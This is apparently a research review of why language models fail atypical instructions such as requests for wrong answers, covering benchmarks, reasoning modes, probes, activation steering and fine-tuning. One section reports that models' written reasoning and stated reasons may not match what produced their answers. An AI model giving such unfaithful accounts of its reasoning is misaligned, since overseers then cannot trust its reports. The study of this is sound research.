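### Testing examples on atypical instructions

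In Inverse IFEval, Zhang and colleagues gave the models only the prompts, without examples. The paired-instruction test by Farajidizaji and Raina doesn't use examples either, but it would be a good place to start testing their effect. Its prompts consist of an instruction, a question, a line about the output format and the cue "Answer:", so a researcher could insert solved questions without changing anything else.

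Several effects could make models comply more often when the prompt includes examples of wrong answers, so an improvement alone would not show that the examples had overridden a learned default. The table lists conditions that would separate these effects, using multiple-choice questions.

| Instruction | Examples | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a wrong option | None | The usual failure rate |
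| Choose a wrong option | Other questions with a wrong option chosen | Whether relevant examples help at all |
| Choose a wrong option | Film reviews labelled with the opposite sentiment, as requested | Whether it is enough to show that unusual requests are meant literally |
| Choose a wrong option | Ordinary questions from another task, answered correctly | Whether any example helps, for instance by showing the format |
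| Choose the correct option | Other questions with a wrong option chosen | How far examples change the answers without an instruction |

The film reviews are the most informative condition because they can't teach a model how to choose a wrong option in a science question. If they helped the model do this, that would be good evidence that it already had the ability. If only examples from the same task helped, the model might have learned how to do the task from them.

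The wrong answers in the examples should be spread evenly over the four letters, or a model could succeed by copying. They also shouldn't follow a simple rule, such as always being the letter after the correct one. Trying one, two, four, eight and 32 examples would be worthwhile. The results should be reported separately for each set of examples, because an average could hide a sudden switch. A model that still fails with 32 well-chosen examples is much more likely to lack the ability than one that has only failed with three wordings.

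Testing this on Inverse IFEval would require a different example for each type of instruction. A prompt requesting ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs could first show ten pieces of advice about saving money in a single paragraph. The example adds no knowledge about fitness, so success would suggest that a learned default caused the failure without the example. If the instruction requires a set number of deliberate typos, an example would show what counts as a typo, but a model that still produces the wrong number probably has trouble counting.

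For Question Correction, the example could show someone rejecting all four options and giving the right answer. A large improvement would suggest that the models had misjudged what the user wanted.

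## Does reasoning before answering help?

Reasoning before answering usually helps a model follow an unusual instruction attached to an easy task. It often hurts when the prompt resembles a well-known problem, or when the model must follow the instruction while solving a hard problem. Models that reason first do much better on Inverse IFEval. But with thinking mode on, two Qwen3 models solved little more than half as many altered logic puzzles as they did with it off. These results all come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

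### Reasoning models on Inverse IFEval

Zhang and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3, each in a Thinking version that reasons first and an Instruct version that answers directly. At the larger size, the Thinking model scored 54.22 in English and 70.62 in Chinese, compared with 40.28 and 43.28 for the Instruct model. The gaps were wider for the smaller pair. The table shows the larger pair's scores by type, rounded to whole numbers. As before, the labels on the formatting and code rows may be swapped.

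| Type | English, Instruct | English, Thinking | Chinese, Instruct | Chinese, Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately Incorrect Answers | 22 | 58 | 20 | 95 |
| Counter-Conventional Formatting | 22 | 58 | 39 | 69 |
| Intentional Textual Flaws | 36 | 57 | 26 | 71 |
| Counterfactual Answering | 52 | 69 | 50 | 67 |
| Mid-turn Instruction Modification | 59 | 65 | 56 | 81 |
| Code without Comments | 85 | 80 | 71 | 83 |
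| Instructional Induction | 47 | 40 | 58 | 63 |
| Question Correction | 35 | 6 | 45 | 17 |

The largest gain is on requests for wrong answers, where missing ability was already the least plausible explanation for failure. Scores on Question Correction, however, fell sharply in both languages, and the smaller Qwen3 pair had the same drop. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 19 on this type in English, while DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 38 without reasoning. But GPT-OSS-120B also reasons and had the best English score, 66, so reasoning doesn't always cause low scores.

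Zhang and colleagues describe these as comparisons of two modes, but the larger Thinking and Instruct models appear to be separately trained. If so, the gap between their results reflects all the differences in their training, and the Thinking model's success is only indirect evidence of what the Instruct model could do.

### One model with thinking on and off

A cleaner comparison tests the same model with and without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues did this with an earlier version of Doubao 1.6, which did best in both languages when it always reasoned. They also tried an automatic mode, in which the model decides when to reason. In Chinese, this mode did worse than never reasoning.

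A mode that reasons only some of the time should normally score between one that always reasons and one that never does, but it could score below both if it reasons on the wrong prompts. For example, the model may directly answer a request to get five easy questions wrong because the request looks simple, and reason about an exam question with four wrong options because it looks like a problem to work through. The Qwen3 results suggest that both choices would lower the score.

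The comparison with ordinary IFEval also includes Claude 4 Opus with and without thinking. Among the 13 entries, it ranked 5th on IFEval with thinking and 7th without. On Inverse IFEval, it ranked 3rd with thinking and 10th without. Ranks are a crude measure, but thinking seems to have mattered more for the unusual instructions.

Turning thinking off doesn't always stop a model from reasoning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B wrote about 4,100 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition with thinking off, and about 11,400 with it on. In *Path-Lock Expert* (2026), a judge found implicit reasoning in Qwen3-8B's supposedly direct answers on three benchmarks, but none in the answers of the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On problems like these, comparing the two modes means comparing more reasoning with less.

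### Why reasoning might help

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons why reasoning before answering can help. A model can use the extra text to interpret the instruction and plan its response, to write a draft and check it against the instruction, or to recall relevant facts. They take all three reasons from *Thinking LLMs*, a 2024 paper on training models to write out thoughts, and test none of them on Inverse IFEval.

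Recalling facts probably explains little of the gain on deliberately wrong answers, because naming the wrong planet takes no more knowledge than naming the right one. Results on ordinary instructions offer some indirect evidence that checking a draft helps. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models reason and answer, then reread both and revise the answer if necessary. On IFEval, this second step raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 57.7% to 74.3%, compared with 63.6% without any reasoning. Eleven of 14 models improved, but some of the smallest got worse, perhaps because they are bad at finding their own mistakes.

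### Familiar puzzles with a changed premise

Reasoning can also lead a model away from the prompt. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) alters well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer applies. One classic puzzle asks how a population of rabbits grows, and the answer is the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so the population never grows. One reasoning model treated them as "temporarily infertile" and still gave the Fibonacci sequence.

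The dataset has 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. Jang and colleagues describe three patterns in the failures:

- In "interpretation overload", the model keeps finding new readings of a plain condition.
- In "input distrust", it decides that the condition must be a typo or a translation error. One model did this with the statement that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi.
- In "partial instruction attention", it uses only some of the conditions, often the last or most prominent ones.

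They tested four models with thinking on and off. They also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the start of each response took the problem's conditions into account. The table gives the puzzle results in per cent.

| Model | Correct, off | Correct, on | Condition noticed, off | Condition noticed, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 | 84.2 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 | 86.2 | 97.4 |
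| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 | 89.3 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |

With thinking on, Qwen3-235B noticed the condition in 97.4% of its responses but answered only 38.0% correctly. It therefore noticed the condition and still answered incorrectly in at least 59% of responses. With thinking off, that share was at most 35%, because only 35% of responses were wrong. So the additional failures don't come from overlooking the condition. The judge was lenient, though, accepting a response if any part of the opening resembled any step of the reference solution.

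Gemini's score hardly changed, so thinking doesn't have this effect on every model. The 80 puzzles also cover only ten basic ideas, so a model that handles one idea badly will fail several puzzles.

The mathematics results point the same way, with Qwen3-235B falling from 43% to 21% on altered competition problems, but they are less trustworthy. Of the six altered problems printed as samples, three are faulty:

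- The reference solution to an equation includes x = −1, which makes a denominator zero.
- Another solution gives 1/36 as the smallest possible value of a fraction, but (30 − 24)/(7 × 8 × 9), or 1/84, also meets the conditions.
- A third problem asks for the least value of a sum in which one term can be any number greater than 1, so there is no least value.

A model that reasons carefully could lose points on problems like these.

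Jang and colleagues told the models to reason step by step even with thinking off, so they were comparing long reasoning with short reasoning. They also varied the length directly by interrupting Qwen3-32B and making it answer. Stopping it after 2,000 tokens raised accuracy on the altered competition problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered accuracy on the original problems from 73% to 29%. However, OpenAI's o4-mini did somewhat better on the altered mathematics problems with more reasoning effort.

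Some of these failures may come from a reasonable guess that the user made a mistake, since that is more likely than a user wanting a trivial answer to a famous problem. To test this, Jang and colleagues added reminders that the problem contained no typos and that the model must follow it as written. The best of three reminders raised Qwen3-32B from 30% to 43% on the altered competition problems, about the same as its score with thinking off, but helped less on the other mathematics problems. They conclude that the models stayed rigid, but although the samples are small, misreading the user's intention could explain a good part of these failures.

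### Ordinary constraints on top of a task

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on mathematics problems with extra constraints, such as using no commas, writing only in lowercase or ending with a set phrase. Its benchmark, MathIF, has 420 prompts, each with one to three constraints that a program can check. The best model, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on 50.71% of the prompts and met about 67% of the constraints counted individually.

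They also trained base models to reason about mathematics, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning or both. Compliance fell most clearly in Qwen2.5-7B, which followed all the constraints on 16% of prompts before training, 8% after SFT and 10% after reinforcement learning alone. The other base models started at 10% or less, and most of their declines involved only a few prompts, so their results are weak evidence that this kind of training generally harms compliance.

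Compliance was lower when the reasoning was longer. This could be because harder problems need longer reasoning, but compliance also fell when Fu and colleagues made one small model continue each time it would have stopped. They suspect that the instruction has less influence on the answer when more text separates the two.

To test this, they repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then followed all of them on 59.29% of prompts, up from 43.81%, though its share of correct solutions fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. The reminder contained nothing new, so the model was able to follow the constraints on at least some of the prompts it had failed. It seems more likely to have lost track of the constraints than to have lacked the ability or followed a strong default. Once it has lost track, a default of ordinary spelling and punctuation may still determine what it writes.

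Li and colleagues found that prompting 14 models to think step by step lowered the IFEval scores of 13 of them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. The differences were smaller for models designed to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2% in its thinking mode and 90.6% without it, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The biggest losses therefore came from asking models to reason in a way they might not have been trained for.

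Li and colleagues also read the cases where reasoning changed the result. Reasoning helped with strict formats and with requests that go against normal writing, such as using the letter q six times or leaving out the final punctuation. It hurt when the model focused on the content and broke a simple limit, or added a helpful translation to an answer that was supposed to be in one language. Unlike Fu and colleagues, they found no meaningful relationship between the length of the reasoning and compliance. Perhaps length matters only when the reasoning runs to thousands of tokens, as it often does on competition mathematics.

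### When reasoning helps

Differences in what the model has to reason about explain much of the conflict. When a model is asked to answer easy questions wrongly, the instruction is the only difficult part, so most of the reasoning is probably about it. In MathIF, most of the reasoning is about the mathematics, and the ban on commas appears much earlier in the text. With the altered puzzles, longer reasoning also gives the model more chances to return to the solution it knows.

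This would also explain the low scores on Question Correction. That task requires the model to recognize that a question is wrong, while the altered puzzles require it to accept a strange question as written. A model that was too quick to treat questions as mistaken would do well on Question Correction and badly on the puzzles, but Qwen3-235B did worse on both when it reasoned. In both tasks, it treated the question as an ordinary exam question with a standard solution and a correct option. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could plausibly strengthen this tendency, though none of these experiments shows that it did.

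OpenAI's o1 is an exception. It reasons before answering but still gave correct answers when told to play a weak student. The task was easy and the instruction was detailed, so reasoning should have helped if this explanation is right.

A better test would keep the instruction the same and vary the difficulty of the task. Farajidizaji and Raina kept thinking mode off when they asked Qwen3.5 models for wrong answers. Repeating their test with thinking mode on, using both easy and hard questions, would show whether reasoning helps less when more of it goes to the questions themselves.

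### Instructions about the reasoning itself

A user can also give instructions about the reasoning text. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) paired 300 questions with requests such as reasoning in French, in capital letters or in fewer than 80 words. On average, six open models followed the request in 15.6% of their reasoning texts. When the same request applied to reasoning written in the visible answer, they followed it 57.3% of the time.

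How well models followed instructions about their reasoning varied a lot between requests. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model ever reasoned in capitals or in JSON, a structured data format. All the models did substantially better on these requests in their answers, so they were able to write in those formats. The failures look like a learned default that applies to the reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 was told to reason in fewer than five words about 10 + 5, it exceeded the limit in restating the instruction, "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words."

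Kwon and colleagues suggest that training is responsible for this, because developers reward correct answers and pay little attention to how the reasoning is written. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples whose reasoning followed such requests. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. The share of reasoning in capitals rose from zero to 35%. After training on another 715 examples, overall compliance reached 44%, but accuracy fell to 68%.

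If the model already had the ability, we would expect it to improve this quickly from so few examples. But the training and the test used the same six kinds of request, so the improvement doesn't show that the model learned to follow new instructions about its reasoning. The loss of accuracy may come from overfitting, as Kwon and colleagues believe, or from the formats, since a model may reason less well in capitals or under a strict word limit.

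### What a reasoning trace can show

A reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its final answer, can help show where a failure occurred. In Inverse IFEval's cup-of-water problem, Claude 4 Opus had already found the right answer, 75 grams, when it chose 45 from the options. It therefore failed when deciding what to do with its result, which suggests that it always chooses an option by default or that it believed the user required a choice.

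The reason the model gave for its choice is less reliable. Zhang and colleagues say it picked the wrong option closest to 75, but that was 55, and the model chose 45. The model called 45 "a reasonable middle value", which doesn't explain why it preferred 45 to 35. It gave this reason in its visible answer, so the reason may be an explanation written for the user.

A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. In an example from Li and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to repeat the user's request and then name a fashion company. It settled on "Cipher" in its reasoning but answered "Thread". It also repeated the request, which it had failed to do without reasoning, even though it never mentioned this requirement in its reasoning. Li and colleagues count this as a case where reasoning helped, but the written reasoning doesn't show how it might have.

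A reasoning trace that mentions an altered condition shows that the information was available to the model at that point. If the trace later calls the condition a typo, that remark may not have caused the wrong answer. The model might have given the familiar solution anyway and produced the remark as a justification. Such traces therefore don't establish that models notice an altered condition and then override it.

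Changing a model's reasoning and measuring the effect on its answer gives better evidence than reading the reasoning. Fu and colleagues did this by repeating the constraint, and Jang and colleagues by cutting the reasoning short. If a model is asked to answer wrongly, a researcher could delete the sentence in which it restates the request, let it continue from there and see whether it still complies. This requires access to the full reasoning trace, which developers don't always give, so Kwon and colleagues had to leave out Claude and OpenAI's o-series.

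## Can the behaviour be brought out by changing the model instead of the prompt?

A small change to a model can sometimes make it follow an instruction it was ignoring. Researchers have done this by adding numbers to the model's internal state while it writes or by training it a little further. If the change is too small to have taught the model a skill, the model probably had the ability already. Changes to the internal state have produced modest gains so far, nearly all on ordinary instructions about format, length or wording. Further training produces larger gains, but those gains are weaker evidence about what the model could do before.

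### When a small change shows an existing ability

Suppose a model gives correct answers to science questions even when the prompt asks for wrong ones, and fine-tuning on 20 deliberately wrong answers fixes this. Such quick improvement fits a learned default better than a missing ability, because 20 examples can't have taught the model much science. It doesn't rule out a missing ability, though, since the examples could have taught the model to turn a known answer into a different one, which may be the step it lacked.

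Three controls would help:

- Vary the number of examples. If 20 work almost as well as 2,000, the training probably taught the model very little.
- Train a copy of the model on the same number of unrelated examples with ordinary instructions. If the copy improves as much, the deliberately wrong answers weren't the cause.
- Test instructions that the training left out. If training on wrong answers also makes the model write advice in a single paragraph, the examples can't have taught it that.

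The third control is the most convincing when it succeeds, but researchers often skip it. Kwon and colleagues skipped it when they trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow requests about its reasoning. A failure to transfer is less informative, because a model probably has many separate defaults and training might weaken only one.

### Reading the internal state with a linear probe

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, which is its internal state at that point. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read some property from this list. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares the method to the way neuroscientists decode brain scans. It works as follows:

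1. Run the model on many prompts and save the internal state at one layer and one token.
2. Label each saved state, for example by whether the response followed the instruction.
3. Find a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for one label and low for the other.
4. Test these weights on prompts that the probe has not seen.

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues applied this to four small chat models in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (2024). They paired five types of instruction, such as including or avoiding certain keywords, with the same 100 writing tasks. The probe read the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

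They measured the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is guessing. They then treated the probe's weights as a direction D and moved the internal state h along it:

h_new = h + αD

Here α sets the size of the push. The table shows the AUC and the percentage of responses that followed the instruction, with no push, a push in a random direction and a push along D.

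| Model | AUC, new tasks | AUC, new instruction types | No push | Random push | Push along D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.52 | 57 | 55 | 59 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 61 | 54 | 65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.50 | 58 | 56 | 64 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.55 | 71 | 63 | 74 |

The probe predicted success fairly well on new tasks but was close to guessing on new types of instruction. Training on 25 types instead of five didn't help. So there seems to be no general signal that the model is about to follow an instruction, at least none that a linear probe can find.

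Even the good scores may be misleading, because Heo and colleagues seem to have pooled the five types of instruction, and some types were much easier than others. Suppose a model follows the five types 100%, 90%, 80%, 50% and 35% of the time. A probe that detects only the type of instruction would then have an AUC of 0.83, although it couldn't predict which individual responses would succeed. This would also explain why the score fell to chance when the test used a single new type.

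Comparing the probe with simpler predictors would show how much it improves on them. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies models given conflicting instructions, argues that we should expect an accurate probe because a model that produces two different outcomes must somehow encode the difference. It uses surface features of the prompt as its baseline instead of chance, and the probe improves on that baseline by 17 points. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses prompt length in words as a baseline.

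The pushes along D raised success by only 2 to 6 percentage points, while random pushes lowered it. Heo and colleagues calculated D from the whole dataset, including the prompts they then tested, but they report similar, slightly worse results when they used separate data.

Heo and colleagues also investigated what the direction represents, using the two Llama models and 20 prompts that banned certain words. They changed each prompt in three ways: by rewording it, by making the instruction easier, and by replacing the task with one that was supposed to be more or less familiar. Rewording moved the models' internal state in a direction closer to D than the other changes did. They conclude that success depends more on phrasing than on difficulty.

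This is only weak support for the idea that wording matters more than ability, because the test shows which way the internal state moved, not whether the reworded prompts worked better. The paper also seems to describe its familiarity test backwards. It uses tasks with lower perplexity, meaning text the model finds more predictable, but says that high perplexity indicates a familiar task. Banning fewer words may also not make an instruction much easier if the model's trouble is avoiding the one word it is most likely to use.

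A probe is better evidence of ability when it tests for the answer the model should have given. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models and their post-trained versions (the same models after fine-tuning and any preference training). One test asked whether statements were true, including statements with "not". Probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect this. Post-training largely corrected these answers.

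The base models therefore had the information but didn't use it. Whether they had the ability depends on how ability is defined. A probe is trained to make the judgement, so it supplies the last step that the model failed to take. If having the ability means that some reasonable prompt can produce the behaviour, a good probe result is not enough to show it.

### Adding an instruction to the internal state

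Activation steering changes the internal state directly, as Heo and colleagues did, but it doesn't need a probe. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, built a separate steering vector for each instruction. They began with pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction, such as a request for facts about Lionel Messi with and without a requirement to use JSON. If xᵢ and xᵢ⁺ are the internal states at the end of the two prompts in pair i, the average difference over N pairs is

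v = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ)

Averaging removes most of what is specific to Messi and keeps what the instruction adds. The researchers scaled v to length one and added a multiple of it to every token's state at one layer while the model processed a new prompt. For format instructions, they chose the multiple so that the state's position along v matched the average for prompts that contained the instruction.

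A steering vector can also carry information, so it might supply something the model lacks. But it comes from other prompts, so the model must produce anything in the response that depends on the new prompt. The JSON vector, for instance, makes opening brackets more likely, while the model still has to supply the facts and the rest of the structure.

Stolfo and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models on format instructions from IFEval. When the prompt didn't mention the format, the models met the requirement by accident about 10% of the time, and about 30% of the time with steering. When the prompt included the instruction, steering clearly improved compliance in two of the four models. The second result is more relevant to a learned default, because the instruction was already in the prompt and those two models followed it more often when steering strengthened its internal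 effect.

Steering can also adjust answer length. With a vector for brevity, Phi-3's outline of a film plot shrank from 324 words to 23 as the steering strength increased. The same method worked poorly for instructions to end with a particular sentence, because averaging over many examples loses the specific sentence each prompt asks for.

Stolfo and colleagues first tried to prevent the model from using a banned word with a vector for "do not use this word", but this made the word more likely, much as naming a forbidden word in a prompt sometimes does. Subtracting a vector for including the word had the intended effect.

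Adding vectors from instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models to the base versions made the base versions follow format instructions more often. In the 2-billion-parameter model, these vectors worked better than ones computed from the base model itself. The base models could evidently produce the formats, and instruction tuning seems to have made the internal representation of the request more effective.

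Steering usually lowered the quality of responses slightly, about as much as writing the instruction in the prompt did, but a few responses became repetitive or nonsensical. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* describes a similar risk and proposes adjusting the steering strength at each step. A failure under steering is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the ability, since the steering itself may have disrupted the model.

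The same method would suit the requests for wrong answers that the smallest Qwen3.5 models failed to follow. A researcher could compute a vector from science questions with and without the request, then add it while the model answers reading questions. The vector might favour one letter, but it can't indicate which letter is wrong for each question, so an IFFR well below chance would be good evidence that the model had the ability.

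### Interrupting a familiar solution

Jang and colleagues found that reasoning models often return to a well-known solution after the problem has changed. In *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) try to interrupt this without retraining. Their program, STARS, measures how far the model's internal state moves from one token to the next. When the state makes an unusually large jump that also reverses its previous direction, STARS inserts a short text into the reasoning. If the state resembles one from an earlier reversal, the text warns that the reasoning is looping. Otherwise, the text prompts the model to check its new direction against the problem.

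STARS uses the model's internal state only to decide when to insert a text and which one, and doesn't edit that state. This makes it closer to an automatic prompt than to activation steering. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs, on altered mathematics problems and puzzles from Jang and colleagues.

| Model | Maths, unchanged | Maths, STARS | Puzzles, unchanged | Puzzles, STARS |
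|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.5 | 53.1 | 28.5 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.1 | 54.6 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 56.5 | 58.9 | 73.3 | 76.4 |

All the scores went up, but judging by the percentages, there were only 52 mathematics problems and 33 puzzles, so the largest gains were about three items per run. Some of the altered mathematics problems are also faulty.

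The inserted texts contain no information about the problem, so where they turned a wrong answer into a right one, the model could probably already find the solution. It is less clear that STARS detects the right moments to insert them. When the two texts were swapped, so that the model received the wrong one each time, the 7B model still scored 53.8% on the mathematics problems. Inserting the same texts at random points would show whether any interruption helps.

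The 7B model's accuracy fell from 48.1% to 33.1% when its reasoning was stopped at jumps where it was confident in its next token. Qwen3-32B, by contrast, did better on altered problems when Jang and colleagues cut its reasoning short. Confidence may be a bad signal for when to stop, because a model can be very confident in a familiar but wrong solution.

### Training on arbitrary labels

Symbol tuning is an older method, but it comes closest to the third control. Instruction tuning had left Flan-PaLM less able to follow reversed labels than PaLM, its base model. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 classification datasets. They removed the instructions and replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary words, numbers or strings of letters, so the model could work out the task only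 from the examples in the prompt.

After this training, Flan-PaLM followed reversed labels much more often. Average scores rose by 26.5 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion and 34.0 for the 540-billion. The new scores roughly matched or exceeded those of the base models. The tests used datasets that neither round of fine-tuning had included.

The training taught the model to take a label's meaning from the examples, and the model still did so when the examples contradicted the label's usual meaning. It can't have taught the model a rule like "give the opposite of the usual label", because it contained no reversed labels. If Wei and colleagues had trained on reversed labels, the model might just have learned a second fixed habit.

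But the average after symbol tuning was still not significantly better than random guessing. Much of the gain came from models no longer giving the usual label, and they followed the reversed labels well on only some datasets. The smallest model also lost 6.3 points on ordinary prompts with instructions and meaningful labels, which suggests that the training weakened its use of label meanings in general.

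Symbol tuning ran for 1,000 to 4,000 steps with 32 sequences in each, which is enough training that it could have taught the models something new. The base models already had the ability to some extent, and this is a better reason than the length of training to think that symbol tuning restored it.

### Training on more varied constraints

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested whether skill at IFEval's constraints carries over to other constraints. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts with 58 new constraints that a program can check, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. These 2025 scores don't show how well current models do.

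Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the constraints in IFEval. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap between the two scores, since many developers generate training data for exactly those constraints. But the new constraints also look harder. For example, keeping a 2:1 ratio takes more planning than avoiding commas. The gap therefore reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty.

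They then used reinforcement learning to train models on the IFEval constraints and 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench. The reward depended on how many constraints a response met. The table shows results for Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, at successive stages. AlpacaEval tests general response quality.

| Training stage | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
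| After preference training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| With added training on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| The same, with a reward for quality | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The first two rows are a rare direct measurement of what preference training adds to SFT. Preference training improved compliance on both tests, so it doesn't generally make models worse at following constraints. But the constraints in these tests don't usually contradict a model's habits, so the results don't show how preference training affects compliance with requests for wrong answers.

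More varied training helped with unseen constraints. Scores on IFBench's constraints about words rose from 7.0 to 48.1. Training with several constraints per prompt also helped, as did using a wider range of numbers in constraints such as a maximum number of sentences. In *VerIF* (2025), reinforcement learning on five types of constraint improved performance on most of the other types in IFEval.

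The training that raised the IFBench score also lowered the AlpacaEval score. In one example, the trained model was given a question about how much a flower shop should cut its prices, along with required keywords and a minimum length. It repeated the keywords over and over and didn't answer the question. Adding a reward for general quality restored most of the AlpacaEval score but erased about three quarters of the gain on IFBench.

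These results are better evidence that varied training works than that the model already had the ability. Most runs used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, with 16 attempts at each, so the model had many chances to learn to count words or plan sentences. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses the model produces, so the model must have met some of the constraints occasionally. But a model that learns the easy cases first may later succeed at ones it could not have solved at the start.

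### Does fine-tuning only select a style?

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, models gain almost all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches them which formats to use with people. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023 in a paper on LIMA, a model they fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. If the hypothesis is right, supervised fine-tuning can easily create a learned default but rarely removes an ability, and a little retraining should undo the default.

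Critics have pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning. Others found that training only the last layer of a model isn't enough for reasoning tasks. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that the dispute comes from vague terms. They propose to measure how much information it takes to adapt a model:

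C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model's weights θ

The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small change to the weights. Nobody can calculate the exact length of the shortest program that works, but the length of any working program is an upper limit.

A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough to raise the base model Olmo3-32B from below 30% to 72.2% on school mathematics problems. A program that small can't teach arithmetic, so this is strong evidence that the base model already had most of the ability. Instruction following took more information, with the best IFEval scores requiring programs of a little over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. For Olmo3-7B, the best IFEval score took about five times as many bits as the best mathematics score, which is surprising if a response format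 is easier to learn than mathematics.

After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach, though they note that the post-training data included training examples for both tests.

Their definition answers the critics partly by weakening the claim. Under it, a small change can bring out many abilities, but very high scores may need far more information. The definition doesn't settle what actual post-training does, because a developer's fine-tuning is much larger than the shortest program that would work.

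Laubrock's results only partly support the hypothesis. When models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, probes could separate the two kinds of text well, but post-training made the models' answers less accurate on average. This fits the hypothesis, which predicts that models keep the information but use it differently. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, the change arose during SFT. But when Laubrock combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another, the change depended on the lower layers, so it wasn't just style added in the upper ones.

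Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model then judged newspaper and textbook passages more accurately but reversed its judgements of chat messages. A small amount of training can therefore affect how a model judges kinds of text that the training didn't cover, and can make those judgements worse.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured the length of the program needed to make a model do a task, and found that post-training made it much shorter for ordinary tasks. Nobody seems to have applied this measure to atypical instructions, where the two explanations predict different results. If SFT creates a default of answering correctly, the program needed to get wrong answers should become longer after SFT. If the base model lacks the ability, that program should already be long before SFT.
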